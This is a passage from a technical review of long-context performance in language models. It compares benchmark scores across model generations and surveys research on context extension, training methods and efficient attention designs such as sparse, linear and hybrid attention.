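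The test's "1M" set is also misleading because 100 of its problems are 256,000 tokens long and only the other 100 are just over a million. Anthropic reports scores for the whole set and for the shorter half, so we can work out the score for the longer half. Opus 4.6 averaged 41.2 percent on all the BFS problems and 61.5 percent on the shorter ones, so it must have scored about 21 percent on the longer ones.

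The table does the same for other Claude models. The scores for Opus 4.7 come from thezvi. Those for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 come from Agentpedia, which took them from Anthropic's system card. The fourth column is based on the assumption that Anthropic kept the same mix of problems throughout.

| Model | BFS, 256,000 tokens | BFS, whole "1M" set | BFS, about 1 million tokens (calculated) | Parents, whole "1M" set |
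|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.9% | 25.6% | 6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5% | 41.2% | 21% | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 58.6% | – | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 50% | 83.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1% | 79.4% | 68% | 97.5% |

Progress on BFS has been as fast as on MRCR, without the reversal. Longer inputs still lower scores substantially, but less than they did for earlier models. When the network grew fourfold, Opus 4.6 kept about a third of its score, Opus 4.8 almost three fifths, and Mythos 5 about three quarters.

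Even Mythos 5 does noticeably worse on GraphWalks over a million tokens than over 256,000. Some of the drop may come from the problem itself getting harder, rather than from a failure to use distant text, because a bigger network can have more arrows to follow at each step. GraphWalks does not control for this.

Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026 with more safeguards, so these scores are close to those of a model customers could use.

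The best models from different companies are hard to compare on long inputs because the companies now publish different tests. OpenAI's release table for Astra has MRCR scores for its own two latest models but blanks for Claude and Gemini, and it omits GraphWalks, although OpenAI created that test. Anthropic left MRCR out of the system card for Mythos Preview, the model before Mythos 5, and Cherny said it would stay out. By the end of the year, some headline comparisons had no long-input tests at all. Anthropic compares Claude Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on 14 tests, from programming to robotics and protein design, but includes no long-input test like MRCR or GraphWalks.

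### Questions that need most of the text

The model needs only a small part of the input to answer a question in MRCR or GraphWalks, such as eight poems in the first or a few dozen arrows in the second, but it has to find them. Oolong is an aggregation task. A typical question might ask how many of several thousand messages are complaints, or whether complaints outnumber compliments, so the model has to judge each message and keep a tally.

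Oolong gives partial credit for numerical answers, and the credit shrinks quickly as the error grows. A model that skips a few messages can therefore still earn some credit, while one that guesses a round number usually can't.

Other tests are designed to resemble real work. LongBench v2 has 503 four-option multiple-choice questions about long documents, dialogues, tables and code, with inputs from 8,000 to 2 million words. Random guessing would score about 25%. AA-LCR, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions that require analysis across several documents.

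Both tests are closer to what users want from a long window, but neither controls input length, so a low score may only mean that the questions were hard. AA-LCR also has only 100 questions, so chance alone can move a score by almost ten points either way.

### Twenty-six models at eight lengths

ATLAS, which researchers at the Chinese company Meituan and Fudan University published in May 2026, combines all of these tests. It predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, so it describes the field as it stood in the spring. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models on 6,438 problems covering eight abilities:

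- Retrieval, for which they used MRCR with eight items
- Aggregation, for which they used Oolong
- Multi-step reasoning, for which they used GraphWalks
- Question answering, in which the model identifies the passages that bear on a question
- In-context learning, in which it sorts new examples after seeing many labelled ones
- Code understanding, with questions about large programs and bugs to fix
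- Memory of a long conversation
- General assessment, for which they used LongBench v2 and AA-LCR

They ran the first seven at lengths that double from 8,000 tokens to a million, except that the code tests start at 32,000. For each ability, they then calculated the model's average score over all lengths up to a limit by plotting score against length and dividing the area under the curve by the width of the range. They did this once with a limit of 128,000 tokens and once with a limit of a million.

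The second average depends mostly on scores for the longest inputs, because the interval from 512,000 to a million tokens makes up half of the range. Scores at 256,000 tokens and above account for 82 percent of the weight.

Huang and colleagues gave each model a single score by averaging its results on the three basic abilities, averaging its results on the four applied ones, and taking the harmonic mean of those two averages and the general assessment. A harmonic mean gives more weight to low scores than an ordinary average does, so a model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 gets 54 instead of 70.

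On this measure, the 26 models lost an average of 24.3 percent of their score when the limit rose from 128,000 to a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, 8.5 percent, and GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost the most, 60.5 percent.

These percentages are easy to misread because they compare averages over two ranges of input length, not scores at two lengths. A model might score 80 at every length up to 128,000 tokens, then 60, 40 and 20 as the input doubles three more times. Its average would fall from 80 to 46, a loss of about 43 percent, but its score at a million tokens would be three quarters lower. The general assessment is also the same under both limits, which makes the overall loss look even smaller.

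The method also exaggerates the losses because the researchers cut the middle out of any input that was too long for a model. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 200,000 tokens and GPT-5.2 accepted 400,000, so most of a million-token input never reached either model. Their losses partly reflect the size of their context windows rather than how well they reason over the text that fits.

| Model | Score up to 128,000 tokens | Score up to 1 million tokens | Loss |
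|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.8 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.7 | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.0 | 62.6 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17% |

OpenAI's three models score nearly the same on inputs up to 128,000 tokens, but on longer inputs, up to a million tokens, each clearly beats the one before it. OpenAI evidently improved its models' use of long inputs more than their use of shorter ones. Anthropic improved both between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The margins of error are typically one or two points, too small to account for these differences.

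The ranking of the 26 models depends on the maximum input length. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first when inputs are limited to 128,000 tokens, and Opus 4.6 ranks first when the limit is a million. Twenty models change places between the two rankings, including GPT-5.2, which drops from fourth to eighth.

### Which abilities fade

Scores fell most on retrieval and question answering, where several models lost more than 40 percent and a few lost more than 70 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accepts a million tokens, fell from 85.0 to 49.7 on retrieval when the limit rose, but still scored 98.3 on in-context learning. Code understanding scores fell less and more evenly.

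Scoring rules probably explain some of this pattern. Anthropic gives partial credit on MRCR, but Huang and colleagues gave credit only for an exact match. Their question-answering test is also all or nothing, because the model has to name every required passage. If a question needs three passages and a model has an independent 90 percent chance of finding each, it gets full credit only 73 percent of the time. On tests like these, small lapses cause large drops in score. Some of the code questions, by contrast, are multiple choice, so even a model that has lost track of the program gets some right by guessing.

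Models may also not need the whole input to do well on the in-context learning test. GPT-5.2 scored 98.0 on inputs of up to a million tokens, even though the longest ones exceeded its context window and the researchers had cut out the middle. It evidently classified new examples almost perfectly with more than half of the labelled ones missing. A high score is therefore poor evidence for Amodei's hope that models will learn a job from a very long context.

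### Whether reasoning protects a model

Of the 15 models that reason by default, 11 lost less than 25 percent overall. Models without reasoning lost from 19.8 to 60.5 percent. Huang and colleagues call this a correlation because the two groups also differ in training and in how much the models are allowed to write.

Their results contain a better comparison, because they tested three models both with reasoning and without it.

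| Model | Loss with reasoning | Loss without | Score up to 1 million tokens, with reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23% | 20% | 54.4 | 50.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27% | 32% | 47.1 | 40.6 |
| GLM-5 | 31% | 25% | 44.3 | 37.3 |

Reasoning raised all three models' scores, but two of them lost a larger share of their score with reasoning than without it. Three models are too few to settle much, but reasoning models in general probably lose less mainly because they are newer and stronger, not because they reason. This agrees with Chroma's result on chat histories.

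### How much one score predicts

MRCR scores may not predict how well a model does on other long-input tasks. Huang and colleagues compared how models ranked on different abilities, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, the ranking on retrieval correlated strongly with the rankings on multi-step reasoning (0.86) and aggregation (0.80), but hardly at all with the ranking on code understanding (0.07).

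This supports Cherny's position more strongly than he may have known. MRCR scores and the other basic tests are almost useless for choosing a model to work on a large program, at least among these 26 models. GPT-5.2 ranked third on the basic abilities and twelfth on the applied ones, while Kimi K2.6 ranked eighteenth on the basic abilities and sixth on the applied ones.

The high correlations may also be misleading. A strong model tends to do well on most tests, so two tests can rank 26 models of very different strength similarly without measuring the same ability. For example, Opus 4.7's MRCR score fell by more than half while its GraphWalks scores rose. Astra's 96.3 percent is therefore good evidence that it can find and order similar passages, and a reason to be mildly optimistic about graph problems and counting. An experiment like nrehiew's LongCodeEdit would be much more informative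 about code.

### Beyond a million tokens

Mirendil's Fern accepts ten million tokens, ten times the length of Astra's longest test. That is about half a million lines of code, or several days of an agent's work. Mirendil says one researcher working with AI agents pre-trained the base model in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of computing. Further training then produced Fern.

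Mirendil used RULER to check that Fern 0.1's long window basically works and promised full results later, according to the DoNews report *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026). RULER is a sensible first check, since a model that fails it can't be using its window. But it is a weak basis for claims about reasoning, because its retrieval tasks are much easier than MRCR and its aggregation tasks were already too easy for the strongest models.

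A model's score at a million tokens isn't enough to predict its score at ten million. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90 percent on the shorter texts, then lost 18 points when the input doubled. Astra's only visible loss also came in the last doubling, and ten million tokens is more than three doublings beyond a million.

Anthropic says Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. Its evidence came from the card game Slay the Spire, where access to stored notes improved Fable 5's play three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. That test involves an agent keeping notes outside its context window, which is a different ability from reasoning over one very long input. Inputs in MRCR, GraphWalks and ATLAS reach about a million tokens, and the longest in LongBench v2 are roughly 2.7 million.

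## Whether training on longer text removes the losses

Scores on inputs near a million tokens rose sharply during 2026, but the developers have not explained which changes produced the gains. Amodei attributes the losses to training models at one length and serving them at another. If he is right, training on longer text should remove most of the losses. University groups and developers of open models have tested this by changing the training text, the position encoding or the reward and measuring the results on long inputs. Most used models with 30 billion weights or fewer and inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

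### Rotary encoding and how developers stretch it

Most open models mark positions with rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It splits the numbers in each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, as *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. For a token at position m, the model turns arrow j through an angle of m × θ_j, where

θ_j = b^(−2j/d).

Here d is the number of entries in a query, j runs from 0 to d/2 − 1, and b is a constant called the base. When a query at position m meets a key at position n, pair j adds

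|q_j| × |k_j| × cos(α_j + (m − n) × θ_j)

to their score, where α_j is the angle between the two arrows before the model turns them. Only the distance m − n matters, so a model that has learned to look three tokens back can do it anywhere in the text.

Problems start when two tokens are farther apart than any pair in a training sequence. Meta's Llama 2 trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, with d = 128 and b = 10,000. Its fastest arrow turns 57 degrees per token, but its slowest turns only 27 degrees over 4,096 tokens. Over 32,768 tokens, the slowest arrow turns 217 degrees. For a query and key whose slowest arrows start out aligned, the cosine of the angle between them never fell below 0.89 in training, but it is −0.8 at this distance, so these arrows now lower the score instead of raising it. *Jet-Long* (2026) describes the resulting scores as erratic, and lists the dilution of attention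 over many tokens as a separate cause of failure.

Position interpolation, a method from 2023, divides every position by a fixed factor s. With s = 8, token 32,768 gets the angles that token 4,096 had before, so the model meets no unfamiliar angles. But the fastest arrow now turns only 7 degrees per token. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) explains that a shift of one token can then change the score too little for the model to tell neighbouring tokens apart, which hurts tasks such as fetching the item right after a marker.

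Two other methods from 2023 avoid slowing the fastest arrows. NTK-aware scaling raises the base b, which slows the slowest arrows most. YaRN slows the slow arrows by the full factor, keeps the fast ones unchanged, blends the two in between, and adjusts the sharpness of attention to counter dilution. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) removes the position encoding after pre-training, then retrains the model briefly at its original length.

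These methods give a model angles like those it was trained on, but they don't train it to use distant text. Developers therefore usually stretch the encoding and then continue training at the new length. *TuringLLM* (2026), for example, describes raising the base from one million to five million while extending training sequences from 32,000 tokens to 128,000. It reports results at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens separately, as tests of lengths not used in training.

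### Distant positions are rare within the training length

Llama 3.1 was trained at 128,000 tokens, the same length at which people use it. Its 70-billion-weight version still has an effective length of only 64,000 tokens on RULER, according to An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*. They attribute this to models getting little practice at long distances even when their training sequences are long.

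In a sequence of L tokens, L − i pairs of tokens are i positions apart. With L = 2,048, a distance of 1 occurs 2,047 times and a distance of 2,047 occurs once. Even if every training text filled the whole sequence, only a sixteenth of the pairs would have distances in the top quarter of the range. Many texts are shorter, and in SlimPajama, a widely used training corpus, that share was below 5 percent.

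An and colleagues trained two models of 1.3 billion weights from scratch, one on sequences of 2,048 tokens and one on sequences of 4,096. They counted a length as effective if the model could find two of four numbers planted in a text of that length. The second model reached an effective length of about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion training tokens, while the first needed about a trillion. Both models reached an effective length of 1,280 tokens after training on about 100 billion pairs of tokens that far apart.

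The figure of 100 billion occurrences can't be a general requirement. In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a model's RULER scores came within a point of their final values after 30 billion tokens of long-context training, which is too few for any distance to occur 100 billion times. A model that already handles shorter text well presumably learns to use longer context much faster than one learning everything at once.

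The stronger evidence comes from a remedy that involves no training. An and colleagues' method, STRING, replaces rare distances between tokens with common ones. In a nine-token text, the distances from the last token normally run from 8 down to 0. STRING relabels them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, then adjusts the labels so that neighbouring words stay close. Across seven open models, this raised scores on the four-number test by 18 points on average. It also added more than 10 points for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B on two broader benchmarks, including RULER.

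Since the weights never changed, these models could already use much of the distant text, but the unfamiliar distance labels interfered. This fits Amodei's general idea well. It also means a developer can train at exactly the serving length and still leave the far end of the window undertrained.

### Few texts need their distant parts

Training on longer text helps only if the distant text is useful for predicting what comes next. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) estimates that models see over 95 percent of their pre-training tokens in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer. Llama 3's long-context stage covered about 800 billion of roughly 16.4 trillion tokens. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, publishes its models' training data. Its pool of long documents for Olmo 3 held 639 billion tokens, nearly all from scientific PDFs, with no books or transcripts.

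Adding more long documents doesn't reliably help. The same paper reports that the SmolLM3 team found no further gain on RULER or HELMET from extra code repositories, books and long web pages. Short documents can be joined to fill the sequence instead, but a page about football doesn't help a model predict a page about tax law. *EntropyLong* (2025) argues that models trained this way can attend over a long span without learning to use it.

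Developers have tried several ways to manufacture the missing connections:

- *NExtLong* (2025) describes inserting extra text between passages that depend on each other, so that a short dependency becomes a long one.
- EntropyLong's method keeps a distant passage only if it measurably reduces the model's uncertainty about what comes later. Its creators built a corpus of 128,000-token texts this way.
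- For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers planted questions and answers inside long documents and trained at four lengths, the longest about 262,000 tokens.

### Giving more weight to the tokens that need distant text

Ordinary training counts every token equally, including the many that a model can predict from the last few words. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) instead gives more weight to tokens whose probability differs more between a model given a long stretch of text and one given only a short stretch. Each token's score is the absolute value of ln(p_short / p_long), where p_short and p_long are its probabilities under the short-text and long-text models.

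In an example from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the name Melquíades returns after an absence of 10,000 tokens. The long-context model gave the first piece of the name a probability of about 2.3 percent, compared with 0.8 percent from the short-context model, so the piece got a high weight.

The researchers extended Llama 3 8B's context window from 8,000 tokens to 32,000. In the last two rows of the table, the weighting gives all low-scoring tokens a weight of zero. MMLU tests general knowledge with short questions.

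| Version of Llama 3 8B | RULER, 8,000 tokens | RULER, 32,000 tokens | LongBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.2 | – | 35.6 | 65.4 |
| Encoding stretched, no training | 88.6 | 66.6 | 38.2 | 62.3 |
| Trained at 32,000, equal weights | 91.8 | 87.4 | 44.4 | 63.4 |
| Weighted by comparison with the original model | 91.7 | 88.8 | 45.1 | 63.7 |
| Weighted by comparison with itself on shortened text | 91.9 | 88.7 | 46.5 | 60.2 |

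This is close to the experiment needed to test Amodei's explanation. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the model lost 22 points when the encoding was only stretched and about 4 after training at the full length, so training removed roughly four fifths of the drop. Weighting removed a little more.

Ordinary training lowered MMLU scores by about two points, and the version that did best on LongBench lowered them by five. RULER consists largely of retrieval tasks, though, and 32,000 tokens is a short window by current standards.

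### The design of the model before it sees long text

Developers extend their models' context windows at different stages of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) notes that Meta extended Llama 3.1 before the late-stage training that follows pre-training, Alibaba extended Qwen after it, and the makers of GLM 4.5 waited until after the first round of instruction training. Comparing finished models therefore can't isolate what makes one better at long inputs.

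Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, built a set of models that can. OlmPool, from Ai2 and its university partners, contains 26 models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Each trained on the same 140 billion tokens, then on the same 10 billion tokens in sequences of 64,000, with the same recipe for stretching the encoding. Training them took about 170,000 hours of H100 time. The models differ in four design choices, all taken from the Llama, Qwen or Olmo families:

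- **Normalisation.** Some models rescale queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them, which keeps training stable. Taking this out of Olmo 3's design, and moving another normalisation step, gained 6 points on HELMET at 32,000 tokens. Making the reverse change to Llama 3's design cost 3.8.
- **Shared keys and values.** The more query heads shared one set of keys and values, the worse the model did on long inputs, even with the total number of weights held roughly equal.
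- **Sliding windows.** In three of every four layers, the model attends only to the latest 4,096 tokens. On average this cost one or two points.
- **Pre-training length.** Pre-training at 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192 also cost one or two points.

The losses compounded when models combined these design choices. Sliding windows lowered scores by 1.1 points in a model where every head had its own keys and values, and by an average of 9 points in models whose heads shared them. Across the 26 models, HELMET scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The number of these choices in a model predicted its score better than any single choice did, and accounted for 67 percent of the variation.

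Sharing keys and values saves money but may harm quality, since it evidently gives the model fewer ways to represent what it has read.

Short tests predicted little about how the models would perform on long inputs. Average results on 16 standard benchmarks before the extension explained only 17 percent of the variation in later long-input scores. The shortest version of HELMET, at 8,000 tokens, explained 32 percent, and prediction error during the long-context training explained 6 percent. The models performed similarly on short text because they had the same data and nearly the same design, and differences appeared only when they had to use information from much earlier in the text.

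Bertsch and colleagues then tested whether a weak design could catch up with more long text or had "a fundamental capability gap". They trained three designs, the worst one, Olmo 3's and Llama 3's, on a further 1 billion, 10 billion and 50 billion tokens of long text. All three improved, but the gaps between them stayed about the same. The worst design scored lower after 50 billion tokens than Llama 3's did after 1 billion. At 50 billion tokens, long text made up 26 percent of all the models' training text.

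The result held in two other tests. In the first, two designs had their context length extended after 70 billion, 140 billion, 280 billion and 2 trillion tokens of pre-training, and the better design stayed ahead. In the second, all three designs tested scored lower with a two-stage YaRN extension, but their order stayed the same.

The gap comes from a few settings that a developer can change in the next model, so "fundamental" is too strong if it suggests a limit on attention. The gap is still a problem for the simplest version of Amodei's claim, because a company that discovers it after pre-training may not be able to remove it by training on more long text. Larger extensions might close it, since 140 billion tokens is under 1 percent of what Llama 3 405B was trained on.

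The normalisation result may arise because rescaling queries and keys to a standard size makes it harder for a model to give the right token the larger lead in score that long texts require. Consistent with this, the models that rescaled them gave less attention to planted facts while reading.

### Rewarding correct answers over long inputs

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem that most tokens can be predicted without distant text, because the reward depends on an answer that requires that text. Training this way on long inputs takes a lot of compute, so researchers have trained on fairly short inputs and tested on longer ones.

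In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with questions that require facts from several documents and added unrelated documents until each input reached about 16,000 tokens. They then hid the question at the end of a chain of random codes. The model receives the first code, finds where it points to the next, and continues until the last link reveals the question. Decoy chains lead to the wrong questions.

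Training on document questions with hidden chains raised the average score on five sets of document questions from 48.9 to 72.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 53.1 to 74.2 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Training on the same kind of questions without the hidden chains raised the smaller model's score to 66.2. Three of the five test sets also supplied training questions. On the other two, the smaller model gained 14 and 18 points.

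These gains show better reading, but not necessarily smaller losses as inputs get longer. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the smaller model gained 14.1 points on inputs under 16,000 tokens and 14.8 on inputs of 32,000 to 64,000. RULER separates the effect of length from general skill more clearly.

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3 | 89.5 | 81.8 | 69.4 |
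| After training | 93.4 | 91.4 | 86.2 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.4 | 92.5 | 82.3 | 73.6 |
| After training | 95.4 | 95.1 | 87.1 | 79.9 |

Training at 16,000 tokens removed about a quarter of the drop in performance between 16,000 and 128,000 tokens. It did little harm on short inputs, partly because Wang and colleagues mixed in 5,000 short maths problems. MMLU scores rose by 2.8 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger, while scores on a test of following instructions fell by 0.3 and 2.6 points respectively.

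Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a wider mixture of about 14,000 problems in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, with inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. Some problems copied the ordering task in MRCR. Others scattered the conditions of a hard maths problem through irrelevant text, in direct response to the experiments by Levy and Du and their colleagues. Training raised the average score on seven long-input benchmarks by 7.2, 3.2 and 6.4 points for three Qwen3 models. When a model trained on only one of the three problem types, the maths problems helped most.

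The gains shrank with length. On LongBench v2, the smallest of the three models gained 8.6 points on inputs under 64,000 tokens, 6.9 up to 256,000, 4.6 up to 512,000, and 2.1 beyond that. It received at most 230,000 tokens, so it can't have read the longest documents in full. Scores on GraphWalks barely changed (+1.1, −1.3 and +1.8 points). Claude's scores on the same test roughly tripled in about a year, so Anthropic must have done something beyond this recipe, whether in scale, data or method.

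### Writing the input into the weights

A model can also train on its input while reading it, a technique called test-time training. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a model with a sliding window of 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model updates some of its weights to better predict the text it has just read. The updated weights carry information forward after the text has left the window. During the original training, the researchers chose starting weights that would improve most from these updates.

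A model with 3 billion weights and an 8,000-token attention window predicted the next token in books slightly better than a model with dense attention, at every length up to 128,000 tokens. It also read 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast. But when a simple passkey was hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, it found the passkey 6 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for dense attention. Its score halved with each doubling of length, and 8,000 is about 6 percent of 128,000, so the model apparently found the passkey only when it was still inside the window.

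A lack of storage can't be the reason. In a smaller version of the model, the adjustable weights contain 88 million numbers, hundreds of times more than a verbatim copy of 128,000 tokens would need. The model had learned to keep whatever helps predict the next word of a book, and a random number doesn't help with that. Together with OlmPool, this is good evidence that next-token prediction, the main objective of pre-training, does little to train a model to use distant details.

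*PERK* (Chen, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) also trains models to write the text into adjustable weights, but the outer stage of training rewards correct answers to questions about the text. On inputs of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, a half-billion-weight model trained this way beat the same model trained conventionally by 10 points when a question needed one fact, and by 41 when it needed three. It also did better on long lists of student records, where one task was to find the highest, lowest and average grade across all the students. When models trained on 1,000-token inputs were tested on 32,000 tokens, PERK's accuracy still fell by 42 percent, against 52 percent for conventional training. Nobody has shown that the method works at the size of a commercial model.

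Methods of this kind are also slow to train. Tandon and colleagues' model took 3.4 times as long to train as a dense one on 8,000-token sequences, the length developers use for most pre-training.

### How much of the loss remains

Amodei's explanation fits the evidence on retrieval well. Extending a model's context without further training causes large losses, and a modest amount of training at the new length removes most of them at 32,000 tokens. For questions that combine several facts, the published methods raise scores at every length but do much less to narrow the gap between short and long inputs. The best public recipe did almost nothing for following long chains through a network. Chen and colleagues showed gains on aggregation only for models of half a billion weights or fewer, on inputs of up to 8,000 tokens.

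Training on longer text also doesn't help if the added text is poor. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on records of command-line work at 65,000 tokens instead of the usual 32,000. This brought no significant gain, and the model did better when tested in its standard, shorter configuration. Most of the good examples already fit in the shorter window, and the long ones tended to be noisy.

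Nobody outside the large companies has published a controlled comparison of training at a million tokens. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes training in stages of 32,000, 128,000 and 512,000 tokens, which shows that long training is feasible but not how much of the loss it removed. The public evidence supports a weaker version of Amodei's claim, in which the length of the training text matters less than whether the training tasks require distant text and whether the model's design allows it to use that text.

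## Cheaper forms of attention and how well they reason

If compute were the only obstacle to long context, developers could replace dense attention with a less compute-intensive form and lose nothing. Several companies have tried this at full scale, and some large models now use the replacements. Their results are a fairly direct test of Amodei's view, because a developer can change the attention and keep most of the model the same.

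### Smaller constants and slower growth

A method that does 1/32 of dense attention's computation at every length still needs computation that grows with the square of the input length. With the same amount of computation, a developer can use it to process text only about 5.7 times as long (the square root of 32). A method whose computation grows in proportion to length has a larger relative advantage on longer inputs. If it needs 1/32 of dense attention's computation at a million tokens, it needs 1/320 at ten million.

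Only methods whose cost grows more slowly than the square of the context length are subquadratic, but enthusiasts often also use the word for quadratic methods with a smaller constant factor. *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention*, a blog post that covers methods up to late 2025, argues that none of them achieved slower growth without losing quality. The methods that worked in large models were still quadratic, with a smaller constant factor, and the truly linear ones did worse than dense attention on benchmarks once the models were large. The post still describes some of the methods as impressive, but as ordinary improvements rather than game changers.

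### DeepSeek's sparse attention

DeepSeek Sparse Attention, or DSA, appeared in the company's V3.2 model. In each layer, it works like this:

1. A light scorer, the "lightning indexer", compares the current token with every earlier token.
2. The layer keeps the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores.
3. Ordinary attention runs over those 2,048 tokens and ignores the rest.

Let C be the work that dense attention does to compare one pair of tokens. Reading n tokens then takes C × n²/2 with dense attention, and with DSA it takes

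(C/8) × n²/2 + C × 2,048 × n.

The post attributes the factor of 8 to three halvings. The indexer's heads are half the total size of the main attention's, the indexer computes only scores and mixes no values, and it uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

The second term grows in proportion to n, but the first is still quadratic. By this formula, DSA does 6.4 times less attention work than dense attention at 128,000 tokens and 7.7 times less at a million, and the reduction can never exceed a factor of 8. The saving on a whole model is different, because attention is only part of the total cost. In DeepSeek's measurements, the cost of a token at position 128,000 fell by a factor of 3.5 when the model was reading and 9 when it was writing.

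DSA doesn't shrink the KV cache. Each new token may attend to a different set of 2,048 earlier tokens, so the system has to keep the keys and values for every earlier token.

On very long inputs, scoring takes up nearly all the remaining computation. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues calculate in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* that the indexer does more work than the attention it serves beyond about 52,000 tokens, with 16 times as much at a million tokens and 190 times as much at 12 million. They work for Subquadratic, which sells a competing method, but independent measurements show the same pattern. In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026) timed one sparse layer of the open model GLM-5.3-Flash reading ten million tokens, and scoring took 98 percent of the time.

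GLM-5.3-Flash already merges the keys of every four tokens into one before scoring, as DeepSeek's V4 does. *MISA* (2026) describes a small router that picks 8 of the indexer's 64 heads for each token. This method ran nearly four times as fast as DeepSeek's original version and scored within half a point of it on LongBench. Like the earlier changes, these reduce compute by a constant factor but don't change how fast it grows with context length.

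### Fixed-size memory and hybrids

Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, has no KV cache. It keeps a state s, a fixed quantity of numbers, and updates it for each new token x:

s_new = A × s_old + B × x.

The model computes its next output from s alone. A and B depend on the current token, so the model can learn to keep some information and overwrite the rest. Each update takes the same amount of work however much text came before, so the work of reading n tokens is proportional to n, and the memory doesn't grow.

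Linear attention drops the exponential from the attention formula. The model can then add each token's key and value into one running table and read from that table instead of from the individual tokens.

These methods have a lower growth rate because their state is fixed in size, but by the counting argument that state can't hold an arbitrary long text exactly. The post reports that a few pure Mamba models with about 7 billion weights match dense models or do slightly better. No leading large model uses pure Mamba, but this is only indirect evidence against it, because developers might avoid it for other reasons, such as software written for ordinary attention. The post also cites papers on mixed models, whose developers usually found that the pure Mamba versions did worse.

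In *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues (2026) ran a dense model over long fiction books and recorded which earlier tokens received most of each new token's attention. Each token attended mostly to a small set, but the sets differed, and as more tokens arrived they together covered the whole cache. This suggests that even on ordinary text, a system that discards whatever the current token ignores will eventually lose tokens that later ones would attend to.

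Developers therefore mix linear and dense attention. Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, repeats a pattern of three linear layers and one dense layer. Because a quarter of the layers are dense, the attention computation still grows quadratically with input length. For very long inputs, the computation and the KV cache shrink by a factor of only about 4. At a million tokens the model runs 6.3 times as fast as a fully dense one. The speedup beyond a factor of 4 comes from the smaller cache, which lets a company serve more users at once.

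Kimi Linear scored slightly better than a dense model on benchmarks, so no loss from this saving showed up in the tests. But when Moonshot used linear layers throughout, the losses were too large to accept. Moonshot writes that pure linear attention has trouble with "precise memory retrieval and exact copying". Kimi Linear's dense layers evidently make up for this weakness.

### MiniMax changes its mind twice

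The Chinese company MiniMax combined linear and dense attention layers in its M1 model, but returned to dense attention in every layer for its next model, M2. MiniMax explained why in an October 2025 engineering post, *Why did MiniMax-M2 end up as a full attention model?*, which Ramirez and colleagues summarise. The hybrids had matched dense attention on the standard benchmarks, but at larger scale they showed clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning. The software for efficient attention was also less mature, including the tools for reusing a stored cache. In a later paper on the M2 series, MiniMax reported that no efficient variant had reliably matched dense attention in production work on reasoning, coding and agent tasks.

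MiniMax's experience is some of the best evidence that reducing attention's compute can weaken reasoning. The company had good reason to want hybrid attention to work, since it had already released a model that used it. The benchmarks it used during development didn't reveal the problem.

In June 2026 the company reversed itself again. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind its M3 model, which resembles DeepSeek's but selects whole blocks of 128 tokens. A scorer rates every block, and each group of heads attends to the 16 highest-scoring blocks, or 2,048 tokens.

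The paper gives a cost formula for its test model, which has 64 query heads with 128 numbers each. Dense attention takes 16,384 × n² operations per layer, while the sparse version takes

512 × n² + 67 million × n.

The saving is 16-fold at 131,000 tokens and 28-fold at a million, and it cannot exceed 32-fold. On real chips, it was 14-fold for reading a million tokens and almost 8-fold for writing.

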